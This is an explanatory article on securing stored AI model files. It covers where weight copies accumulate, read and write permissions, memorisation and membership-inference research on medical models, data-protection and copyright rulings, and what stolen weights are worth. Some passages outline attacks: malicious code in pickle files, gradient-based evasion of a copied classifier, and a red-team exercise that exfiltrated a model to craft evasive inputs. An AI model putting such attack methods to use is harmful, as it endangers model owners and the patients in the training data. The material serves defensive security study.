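# Access control for stored AI model files

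## What a model file is and where copies of it are kept

Access control for stored AI model files means deciding which people and programs may open, copy, change or delete the files that hold a trained AI model, and enforcing those decisions. It is a branch of computer security, and most of its tools (permissions, encryption, signatures, logs) are older than modern AI. The files are more unusual, because they often take long and costly training to produce, work equally well for anyone who has a copy, and can retain traces of their training data. Access control matters to banks, hospitals and public bodies that run small models as much as to the laboratories that build the largest ones.

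### What training leaves behind

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic containing a great many adjustable numbers. The numbers start out more or less random. During training, a program feeds in some examples, compares the outputs with the right answers, adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this with the next batch. The numbers that result are called weights, or parameters. RAND, a US research organisation, described them in 2024 as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities.

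A model "file" is usually a folder, because a program needs more than the weights to run the model. Kimi K3, a large language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a useful example because it is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the weights for download. Its folder also contains settings that specify how a program should arrange the weights. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists, for instance, 93 layers and 896 "experts", blocks of weights of which the model uses only 16 for any one piece of text. The folder also includes a tokeniser, a table used to cut text into pieces and give each piece a number; K3's has about 160,000 entries. Instead of a tokeniser, a fraud-scoring model needs the list of input columns (amount, country, time since last purchase) and the scaling that the developer applied to each.

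The last component is loading code. The download page for the successor model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives users a command with the option "trust_remote_code=True", which lets the loading software run Python code that comes with the model. Some older formats mix code and numbers in a single file. The best known is pickle, Python's general-purpose format for saving objects. NVIDIA warns that anyone who loads an untrusted pickle risks running an attacker's commands. Because a model file can contain code as well as data, its access rules have to account for both.

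### How large the files are

The size of the weights in bytes is roughly the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight.

| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fraud-scoring network (illustrative) | 1 million | 32 | 4 MB |
| Mid-sized language model | 8 billion | 16 | 16 GB |
| The same model, compressed | 8 billion | 4 | 4 GB |
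| Kimi K3, if stored at 16 bits | 2.8 trillion | 16 | 5.6 TB |
| Kimi K3 at 4 bits | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1.4 TB |

The fraud model would fit in an email attachment. Kimi K3 would fill a large disk or several.

Compression, which engineers call quantisation, rounds each weight to fewer bits, which usually reduces quality somewhat. Real compressed files are a little larger than the simple formula predicts because they also store the numbers needed to undo the rounding. *ProQuant* (2026), a paper on compressing mixture-of-experts models (the type to which K3 belongs), counts two extra 16-bit values for every 128 weights, or a quarter of a bit per weight. One of its models takes up about 61 GB at 16 bits: 58 GB of experts, 1.8 GB of attention weights and 1.3 GB of everything else. Compressing the experts to an average of 2 bits and the attention weights to 4, while leaving the rest unchanged,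 reduces the total to about 10 GB, which fits on a phone.

Making a smaller copy of a model takes much less equipment than running the model. *Kimi K3 GGUF* (2026) reports shrinking K3 from 1,453.8 GiB to 864.81 GiB, in 94 parts, and states that its publisher did not own enough hardware to run the result. This was legitimate because Moonshot had published the weights. But anyone who can read a private model's files can also make a smaller version, under a new name and in a format that a search for the original files may miss.

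An adapter, a file of extra weights that fits a large model to one task or one customer, is smaller still. The usual way to make one is low-rank adaptation, which leaves the large model unchanged and learns a correction to it. For a square table of weights with 8,192 numbers on each side, a full correction would need about 67 million numbers. The adapter instead stores two thin tables, one of 8,192 by 16 and one of 16 by 8,192, which the software multiplies to get the correction. Together they hold 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% of the full set. A complete adapter may run to tens or hundreds of megabytes. If the large model is open-weight, the adapter is the only private part of the system, and it was trained on the customer's own records.

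### Where the copies land

Take a company that sells note-taking software to hospitals and trains an 8-billion-parameter language model for the purpose. (The company is invented; the checkpoint sizes below are real benchmark figures.)

Training happens on a cluster, a group of machines with specialised chips called accelerators. The weights sit in the accelerators' memory, and at intervals the training program saves a checkpoint to disk so that a crash does not wipe out the work. Mazzie (2026), in *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing*, lists the contents of a checkpoint as the parameters, the optimiser state, the state of the random-number generator and some metadata. Optimiser state is the running record that the training algorithm keeps for each weight, and it takes up most of the space. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, gives 105 GB for the checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter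 model, of which 90 GB is optimiser state. For a trillion-parameter model, it gives 15 TB, of which 13.2 TB is optimiser state. The totals are approximate. Slides from OpenSFS (2026), a storage-software group, put the trillion-parameter checkpoint at 18 TB, and Lockwood's rule of thumb of 16 bytes per parameter gives 16 TB. On any of these figures the weights are a small fraction of the checkpoint. Running the model does not require the optimiser state, so a thief with access to checkpoint storage could leave more than four-fifths of the data behind.

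Large training runs save checkpoints often. Meta's Llama 3 run used about 16,000 accelerators for 54 days and had 419 failures. MLCommons used that record to calculate that a cluster of this size should save about 155 checkpoints a day, or one about every nine minutes, so that each failure loses no more than 5% of the progress made since the previous one. This is a modelled target and may not match what Meta did, and a company with eight accelerators would save far less often. Teams overwrite or delete most checkpoints, but they keep some as starting points for later work. A checkpoint from the last day of training is practically the finished model, though its name makes that less obvious. Some clusters write checkpoints first to drives inside each machine and then to shared storage, so there may be two sets.

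When training ends, an engineer removes the optimiser state and uploads the remaining 16 GB to object storage, a cloud service that keeps files in named containers ("buckets") and serves them over the network. The company also enters the model in its model registry, the system that stores model versions and records which one is approved for use. In many set-ups the registry keeps only the record and a pointer to the file, which stays in the bucket. Access to the file then depends on two sets of permissions, and a person needs to satisfy only the looser set to get it.

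People then make more copies in the course of ordinary work. A data scientist downloads the model to a laptop to find out why it garbles drug names. Another engineer makes a 4-bit version for cheaper hardware. The deployment team builds a container image, a package of software that starts up the same way on any machine. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, supplies one for Kimi K3. Teams with small models often put the weights inside the image, so every machine that downloads the image also gets a copy of the model.

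Inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, typically each copy the file from object storage to their own disk before loading it into memory, so twenty servers would hold twenty local copies. In *How to encrypt a trained model on local file system*, a question on the TensorFlow developers' forum, evilChatGPT described this arrangement and called it a security vulnerability because someone on the server could tamper with the local copy. The backup system also copies the buckets and disks every night, on a schedule unrelated to the model, and its copies can outlive the originals by years.

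Some hospitals want the software to work offline, so the company puts the compressed version on tablets. The company's own permissions no longer protect that copy, because the customer holds the hardware. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) that when many products contain the same model, an attacker who gets into one can prepare an attack that works on all the others.

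The model may outlast its product. Moonshot AI built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and the note-taking company will probably do the same for its next version. The old weights therefore stay on disk, and an alteration to them could carry over into the new model.

Permissions set on the registry cover only one of these places. That is why the 2024 revision of the British NCSC's *Machine learning principles* asks organisations to know what they hold, where it is and who can access it, and to give every model an owner who is responsible for it throughout its life. It also suggests recording how to retire or destroy a model, but those instructions are hard to follow if nobody has listed the backups.

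### Reading, writing and who does them

Two kinds of permission matter for any of these copies. Read access lets someone open or copy a model file, and write access lets someone create, replace, alter or delete one.

Reading threatens confidentiality. Someone who copies the note-taking model can run it, sell it, study it for weaknesses or try to recover patients' details from it, and the company's own copy goes on working as before. Nothing breaks, so the company may never notice. Writing threatens integrity, the assurance that the file in use is the one the company approved. A person with write access could swap in a model that leaves allergies out of the notes. The danger does not depend on malice, either. NCSC pointed out in 2022 that data can suffer damage in storage or in transit without causing an error when the program runs, so a corrupted model may go on giving answers, only worse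 ones. (Deletion is a threat to availability, and the protection against it is the same backups that enlarge the reading problem.)

Someone with only read or only write permission can still do harm. An inference server must read the model but has no reason to change it. A program that publishes new versions must write to the registry but may not need to read the old ones, and an attacker who took it over could replace the hospital's model without seeing the original. A single permission for both reading and writing would give both programs more access than they need. The principle of least privilege is that each person or program gets only the permissions its work requires. For model files, that means setting read and write permissions separately for each place a copy is kept.

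Programs account for much of the access to model files. Training jobs save checkpoints, servers load weights when they start, and backup software copies everything. Each signs in with a service identity, an account that belongs to a program. A hospital supplier might give six engineers and thirty service identities access to its model, so a review of only the staff list would miss most of the accounts that can reach it. Human accounts still matter because an intruder can often use them to reach the service identities. Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series*, a security tester's blog series from 2020, outlined an attack in which an intruder takes over an engineer's laptop, moves from there to the production server and gains read and write access to the model file.

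### The standard advice

The usual recommendation is to protect a model file like a database of secrets, by limiting access to a short list of people and programs, encrypting the file, and recording each time anyone opens or changes it. Official guidance is similar. In 2022 the NCSC described datasets and models as "crucial assets" that need protection, and distinguished their theft from their manipulation. It advised organisations to limit access to those with a legitimate need and to log both access and changes. The 2024 revision kept the phrase and the distinction, and applied least privilege to the training environment.

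*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) is written for developers, security specialists and policy staff working with AI systems of any type. Its pages on deployment, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, describe weights as the core intellectual property of the systems that use them and warn of harm if someone steals or alters them. They recommend controls including role-based permissions, encryption in storage and in transit, and keeping weights on secure servers instead of local devices, which would rule out the copies on the data scientist's laptop and the tablets.

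People who ship models inside products have reason to see it differently. In *How Should you Protect your Machine Learning Models and IP?*, Warden (2022) drew on a decade of helping hundreds of teams release machine learning products, at Google and elsewhere. He advised treating training data like source code and model files like compiled executables, the finished programs that software companies give to customers while keeping the source code private. On that view, the tablets are unremarkable and the training data is what needs protection. Which comparison fits a given model depends largely on how much of that data, and what else, a stranger could extract from the file.

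## What someone can learn by reading a model file

Most model files contain no training records in readable form. They contain long tables of numbers, and nobody can identify which numbers correspond to a particular patient or email. But training fits those numbers to the records, and an outsider can recover information about some records from the model. Researchers test for this by trying to make a model reproduce its training text (memorisation), determine whether a given person's record was in the training set (membership inference), or reconstruct an input from the model's responses (model inversion).

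### Memorisation

A language model learns by predicting each next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. Predicting common phrases teaches it grammar and usage. But a phone number that appears in a single email follows no pattern, so the model can only get better at predicting it by storing it. Memorisation means that a model's weights retain particular training records that someone can later recover.

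In the usual test for extraction, the tester splits a passage from the training data in two, gives the model the first part, and has it repeatedly add the most probable next token. The tester counts the passage as extracted if the model's continuation matches the second part exactly. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) applies the same definition to models of health records, where the first part is a patient's earlier history and the continuation might include a diagnosis.

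Carlini, Liu and colleagues showed early on, in *The Secret Sharer* (2018), that a model can reveal text from its training data. They added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 MB of financial news and trained a network on the result. The network had about 600,000 parameters, too few to store the whole text. When they typed the sentence with only the first few digits of the number, the model supplied the rest. They had stopped training before the model's performance on new text began to worsen, so excessive training was not the cause.

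To measure the effect, they planted random secrets, which they called canaries, in training data and calculated the "exposure" of each one:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

The rank is the true secret's position when the tester sorts all possible secrets from most to least probable according to the model. In one experiment the canary was the nine-digit number 281265017. There are a billion such numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. The canary ranked first, and log₂ of 1 is 0, so its exposure was about 29.9 bits, the highest possible. At rank 1,000 its exposure would have been about 19.9 bits, and an attacker guessing in order would have needed a thousand tries instead of roughly half a billion. The second-ranked number differed from the canary by one digit, and the model gave it only about a fifteenth of the canary's probability.

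The same measure can also give reassuring results. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. A canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, and very rare canaries showed no sign of memorisation. Researchers still use the measure, for example on fine-tuned language models (*Unmasking the Secret Code*, 2026) and on models that predict where people will travel (*Secrets Everywhere*, 2026).

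### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training set. The answer may be harmless if the model was trained on the general population, but if it was trained only on people with one disease, finding that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts how well cancer immunotherapy will work, where everyone in the training data has cancer.

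The attack works because models tend to be slightly more confident about their training records than about new ones. Suppose an attacker already has someone's chest X-ray. They submit it to the model, which returns a 91% probability of pneumonia. That figure alone is weak evidence that the model was trained on the X-ray, because some X-rays are easy to read. So the attacker uses reference models, similar models that they have trained or downloaded, to estimate how confident a model would be about this X-ray with and without having trained on it. They then check which estimate fits 91% better.

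Knolle and colleagues ran this kind of attack on seven medical datasets, training 200 models on each to measure the risk to every patient separately. On average the attack did little better than guessing, but for a small group of patients it succeeded almost every time. This group was larger for larger models. On a set of skin photographs, the attack scored 0.95 or more (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) for no patients with the smallest network, but for about one in ten with a large one. The risk also differed between patient groups. Patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% of emergency-department records as in the data as a whole.

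Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue that the danger is overstated in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*. One of their arguments is about base rates. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidates were in the training set, and that an attack flags 10% of these members and 1% of the non-members. It flags 10 members and 9 non-members, so only 53% of the candidates it flags were in the training set. Jebreel and colleagues want at least 95%, achieved against a well-trained model with reasonable resources, and they found that the attacks they reviewed did not meet all their conditions on realistic data.

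Jebreel and colleagues also argue that membership can reveal a hidden detail about someone with certainty only if the training set covers the whole population, since otherwise another person might match what the attacker knows, and that if it does cover everyone, membership is no secret. This argument is persuasive for a general model but less so for the cancer model, where membership is itself the sensitive fact. They acknowledge such cases. Their scepticism is compatible with Knolle and colleagues' results, because an attack that works on one patient in a thousand is serious for that patient even though it is a poor way to search a population.

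### Model inversion

Model inversion works backwards from an output to an input. For example, a face-recognition model might have one output per employee. An attacker starts with a plain grey image and runs the model to get a score for how strongly the image matches employee 12. With the file, they can also compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the score. They adjust all the pixels slightly, score the image again and repeat. *Can we trust machine learned models to keep our secrets?* (2020), by the British technology company Roke, notes that researchers have recovered an approximate image of a face this way, starting from only the person's name.

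Any such attack is limited in what it can recover. If a model consisted only of the average salary of a hundred employees, nobody could work out the individual salaries from it, because countless lists of salaries have the same average. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) makes the general point that perfect reconstruction is impossible if the information a model takes from its training data does not uniquely determine that data.

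### What the file adds to a query box

Much of this is possible without the file, by sending inputs to a running service and studying the answers. Security researchers call this a black-box attack, as opposed to a white-box attack, which uses a copy of the model itself. Having a copy helps more with some attacks than with others.

Reading the model file usually helps a good deal in reconstructing training data. *SoK* (2025), a review that classifies ten reconstruction attacks, found that most current ones assume access to the model itself. However, according to *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025), attackers who use image-generating networks can sometimes get better pictures through queries alone than through the equivalent white-box attack.

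Theorists have disagreed about whether reading the model file helps with membership inference, which means determining whether a record was in the training data. In *White-box vs Black-box*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) derived the best possible attack under certain assumptions about how training distributes the weights. The attack needed only the model's loss on the record, a measure of how wrong its prediction was, so under those assumptions the file adds nothing. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (2024) replaced the assumptions with a more accurate description of training and derived an attack that does use the weights. It beat the leading alternatives, though only in simple settings. *ImpMIA* (2025) searches for the mix of candidate records that best reproduces the weights, since true members should count heavily in that mix.

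A company that runs a model as a service can limit the number of queries, filter the replies, hide the confidence scores and log who is asking, but it can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's machine. A copy also saves work. If a model reproduces a certain passage once in a thousand attempts, a customer would need about a thousand attempts to see it, while someone with the weights can test a suspected passage by computing its probability in a single pass. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used this method for their measurements in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*.

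If the model is a fine-tuned version of a published one, the attacker can also compare the two. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the models' activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing text. From the differences, an AI agent could identify what the developers had tuned the model to do. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) uses the original and tuned weights to look for data that would work equally well for the tuning. The result is a substitute for the private dataset and need not contain any of its records.

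*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) found that a simple classifier could also identify the subject area of an adapter's training data from the adapter alone. The signal was weaker in statistics of the weights than in what the adapted model computed and wrote. Generated text was enough by itself, so a customer who could only query the model could learn the same thing. A competitor might discover that the note-taking company's adapter was trained on oncology notes, without learning any patient's name.

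### How much comes out in practice

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on medical text. The researchers further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight language model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients from 192 American family practices. The notes kept their identifying details, and every patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, such as HIV, depression or a past abortion. The researchers then simulated attackers with different amounts of knowledge about a patient, had the model write a note about the patient, and checked what the note disclosed.

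They also ran the test on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. This matters because a model can guess some diagnoses from age and sex. The last column below gives the difference between the two groups' scores, which is the part of the leak that comes from training on the patient's own notes. Scores are averaged over the six diagnoses and range from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). They cover only the generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis.

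| What the attacker already knows | Score for recovering a diagnosis | Difference due to training on the patient's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, job, number of children | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| The same, plus the name | 0.568 | 0.020 |
| The same, plus some of the patient's medication | 0.593 | 0.024 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, clinician and practice | 0.739 | 0.223 |

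The score jumped to 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV when the attacker had the details on an appointment reminder, which a relative or a billing clerk might easily see. Of the generated notes, 95.9% contained at least one passage of 30 or more tokens copied from the patient's records, and these notes drew on an average of 2.8 different visits. When the model's output indicated an abortion or HIV, it was correct at least 98% of the time. However, about half the patients in each test group had the diagnosis, while fewer than 1% of the training patients had HIV, so a real attacker could be less confident in a positive result.

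Counting copied text also exaggerates the harm. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 36% of the copied tokens were boilerplate, such as lists of normal findings, and 45% of the copied passages appeared in more than one patient's notes. They tested only one model, a raw language model that had not been further trained as a chatbot. They present the result as proof that such leaks can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do.

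Removing names and free text lowers the risk, though it is hard to say by how much. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained on de-identified sequences of medical codes. The model never predicted a sensitive diagnosis often enough to cross their threshold when it was given only basic demographic details. When it was given the first 50 codes of a patient's record, it flagged 202 people for mental-health conditions. About 72% of those flags were correct, but they covered only 11% of the patients who had such a condition. Some correct predictions were ordinary medical inference. For example, one record contained a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is common in people with HIV. Others were harder to explain, such as repeated predictions of alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record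 showed little beyond a history of falls.

Names were surprisingly hard to recover in a study of German hospital records. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 26,306 discharge summaries to draft follow-up plans, a task that requires no names. They then gave it the text just before a patient's or doctor's name and let it continue. It produced the right name once, as did the same model before tuning. When they added the name's first letter, the tuned model was right 91 times and the untuned model 25 times, but each produced only 15 different correct names.

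Szep and colleagues also counted as a hit any name that appeared anywhere in the records. The tuned model scored 11,754 hits and the untuned model scored 9,638, so most of the hits were probably common German names. Any extraction figure needs this kind of comparison with an untuned model to be informative.

Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, tested the model Pythia-6.9B on 500 documents from the Pile, a large public training set, each containing an email address or phone number. For each document, he gave the model the text preceding the address or number, took 32 continuations and looked for an exact match. He counted a match as a leak only if the same detail did not appear when he gave the model unrelated text instead. He found 83 leaks (16.6%), with a much higher rate in computer code than in prose. Standard membership tests on models from the same family had shown no significant leakage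 beyond what a classifier could infer from the text without using the model.

Models also memorise books unevenly, so a low average is little guide to whether a model has memorised a particular record. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models and found that most models had not memorised most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection, but it produced a nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given the book's opening words.

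### Is a model file like a database?

Protecting a model file like a database of secrets, as standard advice recommends, is too lenient in one respect. A hospital can let a nurse see one patient's row in a database but not the next, and can delete a row when a patient is entitled to ask for that. But permission to read a model file covers everything that training left behind, and nobody can find and erase the weights that hold one patient's details. The dependable way to remove a record is to retrain the model without it and replace every copy, including those on laptops, tablets and backup disks.

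Machine unlearning methods are shortcuts that adjust a finished model to suppress chosen information. Szep and colleagues found that one such method made names harder to extract, but it was sensitive to the number and quality of the examples they gave it. Such a method is useful, but it is not equivalent to deleting a row from a database.

If access to a model file cannot be restricted record by record, only people allowed to see the most sensitive record it was trained on should be able to read the file. A hospital that lets only twelve people see its HIV records should not let two hundred download a model trained on them. In 2020, Roke likewise advised organisations to give a model the same policies as its training data unless they could be certain that the information inside it was safe.

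Treating the theft of a model as equal to the theft of its training data overstates the damage, because a thief gets much less from the model. Someone who stole the family-practice records would have the complete histories of 26,948 people. With the model, they would need to know each patient's appointment details in advance, and would get back a mixture of real text, boilerplate and plausible invention, often with no way to tell which was which.

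The strict view is still a sound rule for permissions. The owner rarely knows in advance which records an attacker could recover, and an average across records is falsely reassuring. Limiting downloads also causes little inconvenience when few people need the file. This restriction is harder to justify when the model has to run on customers' devices, and in that case it is better to change the training.

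Differential privacy is a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the weights and adds random noise. Carlini and colleagues found that it was the only measure they tried that eliminated memorisation completely, though it reduced the model's quality. Szep and colleagues found that in one setting it cut the recovery of names by more than 60% but made training unstable. Jebreel and colleagues argue that developers who worry too much about membership inference may lose accuracy unnecessarily.

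Warden's comparison with a compiled program fits models whose training data was never private, such as one that detects engine faults from sound. If the note-taking company treated its model like a compiled program, every customer would receive a file containing traces of patients' records.

### Checking a model before it leaves

Some health researchers already work under the strict rule. In Britain, much research on patient records takes place in trusted research environments, secure computer systems where approved researchers can analyse sensitive data but cannot copy it out. Researchers can normally take out only summaries, such as averages and graphs, after staff have checked that these do not identify anyone.

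A trained model does not fit that procedure well. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), from a publicly funded research project, explains that even simple models are usually too large for a person to inspect, and that nobody can tell by looking at one whether it discloses personal data. It therefore recommends testing models by attacking them. The environment should withhold some of the data from the researchers so that staff can later check whether the model behaves differently on the records it trained on. The staff need machine-learning expertise, and the recommendations suggest charging projects for the extra work.

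The recommendations call for additional controls on deep-learning models, whose many parameters make memorisation more likely, and on instance-based models. Some instance-based models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, make predictions by comparing a new case with stored examples. Their files can contain actual patient records, which anyone with the file can extract without an attack.

The Health Informatics Centre (HIC) at the University of Dundee runs one of these environments and describes its procedure in *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*. Its staff carry out white-box attacks, using a separate model designed to estimate how much of the source data an outsider could recreate. White-box testing is the right choice because anyone who receives the released file can attack it in the same way, but passing shows only that the model resisted the attacks the staff tried. Staff judge the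 risk by the worst case and may refuse to release the model. Moving a model between two projects inside the environment counts as both an export and an import, with the checks for each.

### What regulators and courts have said

If a model file counts as personal data, data protection law applies to the file itself, not only to the records used to train it. DARE UK concluded in 2022 that models trained inside research environments might count, because attackers could use them to learn about the people in the data.

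In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the data protection authorities of the EU's member states, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. To qualify as anonymous, a model must make it very unlikely that anyone could extract training subjects' data directly from it or obtain such data through queries, using any means they are reasonably likely to try. Whether a model qualifies therefore varies from case to case and depends on evidence like the studies above. The family-practice model would have little chance of passing, while a well-tested model trained on coarse, de-identified data would have a much stronger case.

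Copyright raises a similar question about whether the weights contain a copy of a work. Cooper and colleagues separate this from the better-known dispute over whether developers may train on copyrighted books. In their view, a model that has memorised most of a book may itself be a copy under US law, even if extracting the text is impractical. US courts can order infringing copies destroyed, as they have with pirated DVDs, and might in principle do the same with a model file. The issue is more pressing when a developer publishes or shares the weights, because the developer is then passing the possible copy to other people.

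European courts have reached different conclusions about whether a model can be an infringing copy. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German court found that text memorised in a model can be an infringing copy, though the ruling was under appeal in January 2026 (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, *Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the English High Court held that an image generator was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store the photographs. The cases concerned different laws and different kinds of model, and the memorisation studies suggest that how much is memorised will also vary by model and by work.

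### Models that guard something

A spam filter or malware detector may need protection from readers even if it holds no private data, because anyone with a copy can find out in advance what it will miss. When an attacker tries to get a malicious program past the live detector, the owner might notice each query, and the attacker may learn only whether the program was blocked or allowed. With a copy, the attacker can see the exact score for each attempt, use gradients to find the changes that lower it fastest, and make as many attempts as they like in private, so the owner sees only the finished version.

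Embrace The Red's tester found this difference with Husky AI, a small image classifier he had built to recognise huskies. With access to the model, he could very efficiently produce images that fooled it. Without the file, he prepared images on publicly available classifiers, and these fooled those classifiers but not Husky AI. This was one person's experiment on a demonstration system, and he pointed to published research in which such images carried over from one model to another. Keeping the file secret makes evasion harder but does not rule it out.

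Microsoft's red team, staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, succeeded with the same approach against an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud platform. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes the exercise. Using a valid account, the team found the model file and its training data and copied both out by conventional means. They prepared misleading inputs offline, confirmed through an exposed interface to the model that these worked, and then used them to evade the live model. Because they also had the training data, the case does not show how much the file contributed by itself. The more practical lesson is that a login with read access to the model was enough to begin the attack, without breaking any encryption or exploiting a flaw in the model.

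## Why a model file is worth money

A model can be worth stealing even if it has not learned any private records and is not used to protect a system. Its developer had to pay for data, computing and staff who knew how to use them, but a thief who gets the file has the finished model and pays only to copy and run it.

### Making a model and copying one

Published training costs often cover only the last step. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from December 2024. The figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), contrasts it with an outside estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. That hardware presumably served other models too, so the full cost of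 V3 probably lies between the two numbers. (DeepSeek published V3's weights, so they were available without theft.) According to the same report, the computing that goes into the strongest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the leading models of 2026 probably cost far more than V3.

The gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of copying it is just as wide for a small firm. Suppose the note-taking company started from a free open-weight model and fine-tuned it to turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note. The prices here are invented but plausible.

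| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Clinicians correct 6,000 notes, 15 minutes each, at $80 an hour | $120,000 |
| Experiments | Two engineers for four months, at $15,000 a month each | $120,000 |
| Computing | 60 training runs of 96 accelerator-hours each, at $3 an hour | $17,280 |
| **Total** | | **$257,280** |
| Copying the result | 16 GB, at 9 cents per GB | $1.44 |

The run that produced the final model cost $288, about 0.1% of the total. The engineers used the other 59 runs to learn which settings and examples worked, and a thief benefits from those runs too. Copying the file takes about 21 minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Cloud providers usually charge downloads to the bucket's owner, so the company might pay the $1.44 download charge itself.

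Running the model costs the thief the same as anyone else. The note-taking model fits on one accelerator, which costs about $2,200 a month at $3 an hour. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 1.4 TB of weights, would need 18 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each. Those would cost about $39,000 a month, and the thief would also need engineers who can keep such a system working. That is still very little compared with the cost of training.

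A thief saves the $257,000, but the company may lose much less or much more. The company still has its model, but it loses money if a rival uses the copy to win its customers or force down its prices. People who ship models professionally disagree about how likely that is.

### Warden's case for worrying less

Warden advises treating model files like compiled executables, arguing that a file would give a competitor little help in reproducing the results. Warden compares trying to do so to turning a hamburger back into a cow. The competitor could open the file in a viewer such as Netron and see how the layers connect, but most designs are well known and differ only slightly from one another.

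The competitor could also put the copied model straight into a product. Warden considers this easy to spot and to challenge in court, and suggests making it easier still. A developer can train an image model to answer "Duck" whenever it sees a Starbucks logo and have its own app ignore that answer. If a rival's app also reports a duck, the rival has probably copied the model, and small changes to the weights are unlikely to remove the evidence. (Warden calls these traps canaries, though they serve a different purpose from the planted secrets that Carlini and colleagues used to measure memorisation.)

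He thinks even an undetected copy is of limited use because it isn't updated. New drugs are introduced, hospitals change their forms, and the rival's customers have different hardware and patients. The company can correct a few hundred more notes, add them to the 6,000 it has and train again. The rival has only the trained model, perhaps in a compressed form that is hard to modify, and would do better to start from a freely available one.

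Warden would protect the training data. He writes that he could copy most features faster with only the dataset than with all the training and deployment code but no dataset. The dataset records exactly what the product must do, which engineers have spent months working out. This also explains why Google and Meta can give away TensorFlow and PyTorch, the software they use to build models, without losing their advantage.

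This argument is strong for a small, single-purpose model inside an app, where most of Warden's experience lies. It depends on the thief being a competitor who sells openly and whom a court can reach. If a company used the stolen model only in its own back office, nobody outside the company could show the model a Starbucks logo.

### What changes with language models

Large language models, which became common products only after Warden wrote in 2022, are much easier to adapt. A thief can often update one without training it, by pasting the new drug names or the new form into the input. For bigger changes, the thief can train an adapter, which also works on compressed models. At the prices above, a training run costs a few hundred dollars, and changing the model's behavior takes far fewer examples than creating it did. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a leading model's weights as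 an immediately usable capability, which a thief can run and fine-tune without further research.

Warden's other point, that a rival would do better to start from a free model, has become stronger. Few free models could write a passable clinical note in 2022, but many can now. A stolen model is worth only as much as its advantage over the best model the thief could download legally. For the note-taking model, that advantage comes from the clinicians' corrections. If a free model can write equally good notes from a page of instructions, a thief has no commercial reason to take the file, however much the company spent on it.

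Before deciding how strictly to guard a file, a developer can compare its model with the best free ones on the same task. If the developer's model does much better, the file is probably valuable to a competitor. If the results are similar, the developer should probably worry more about patients' details in the weights than about lost sales.

### Weights and know-how

Warden puts training data first because it can produce the next model as well as the current one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar case for "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems noticeably better or cheaper. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, is one example. Others improve a model after its main training or let it run on less hardware.

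The RAND researchers consider some insights more valuable, in certain respects, than any single model. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained further to give the kind they prefer. Someone who had stolen the method before researchers published it would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on.

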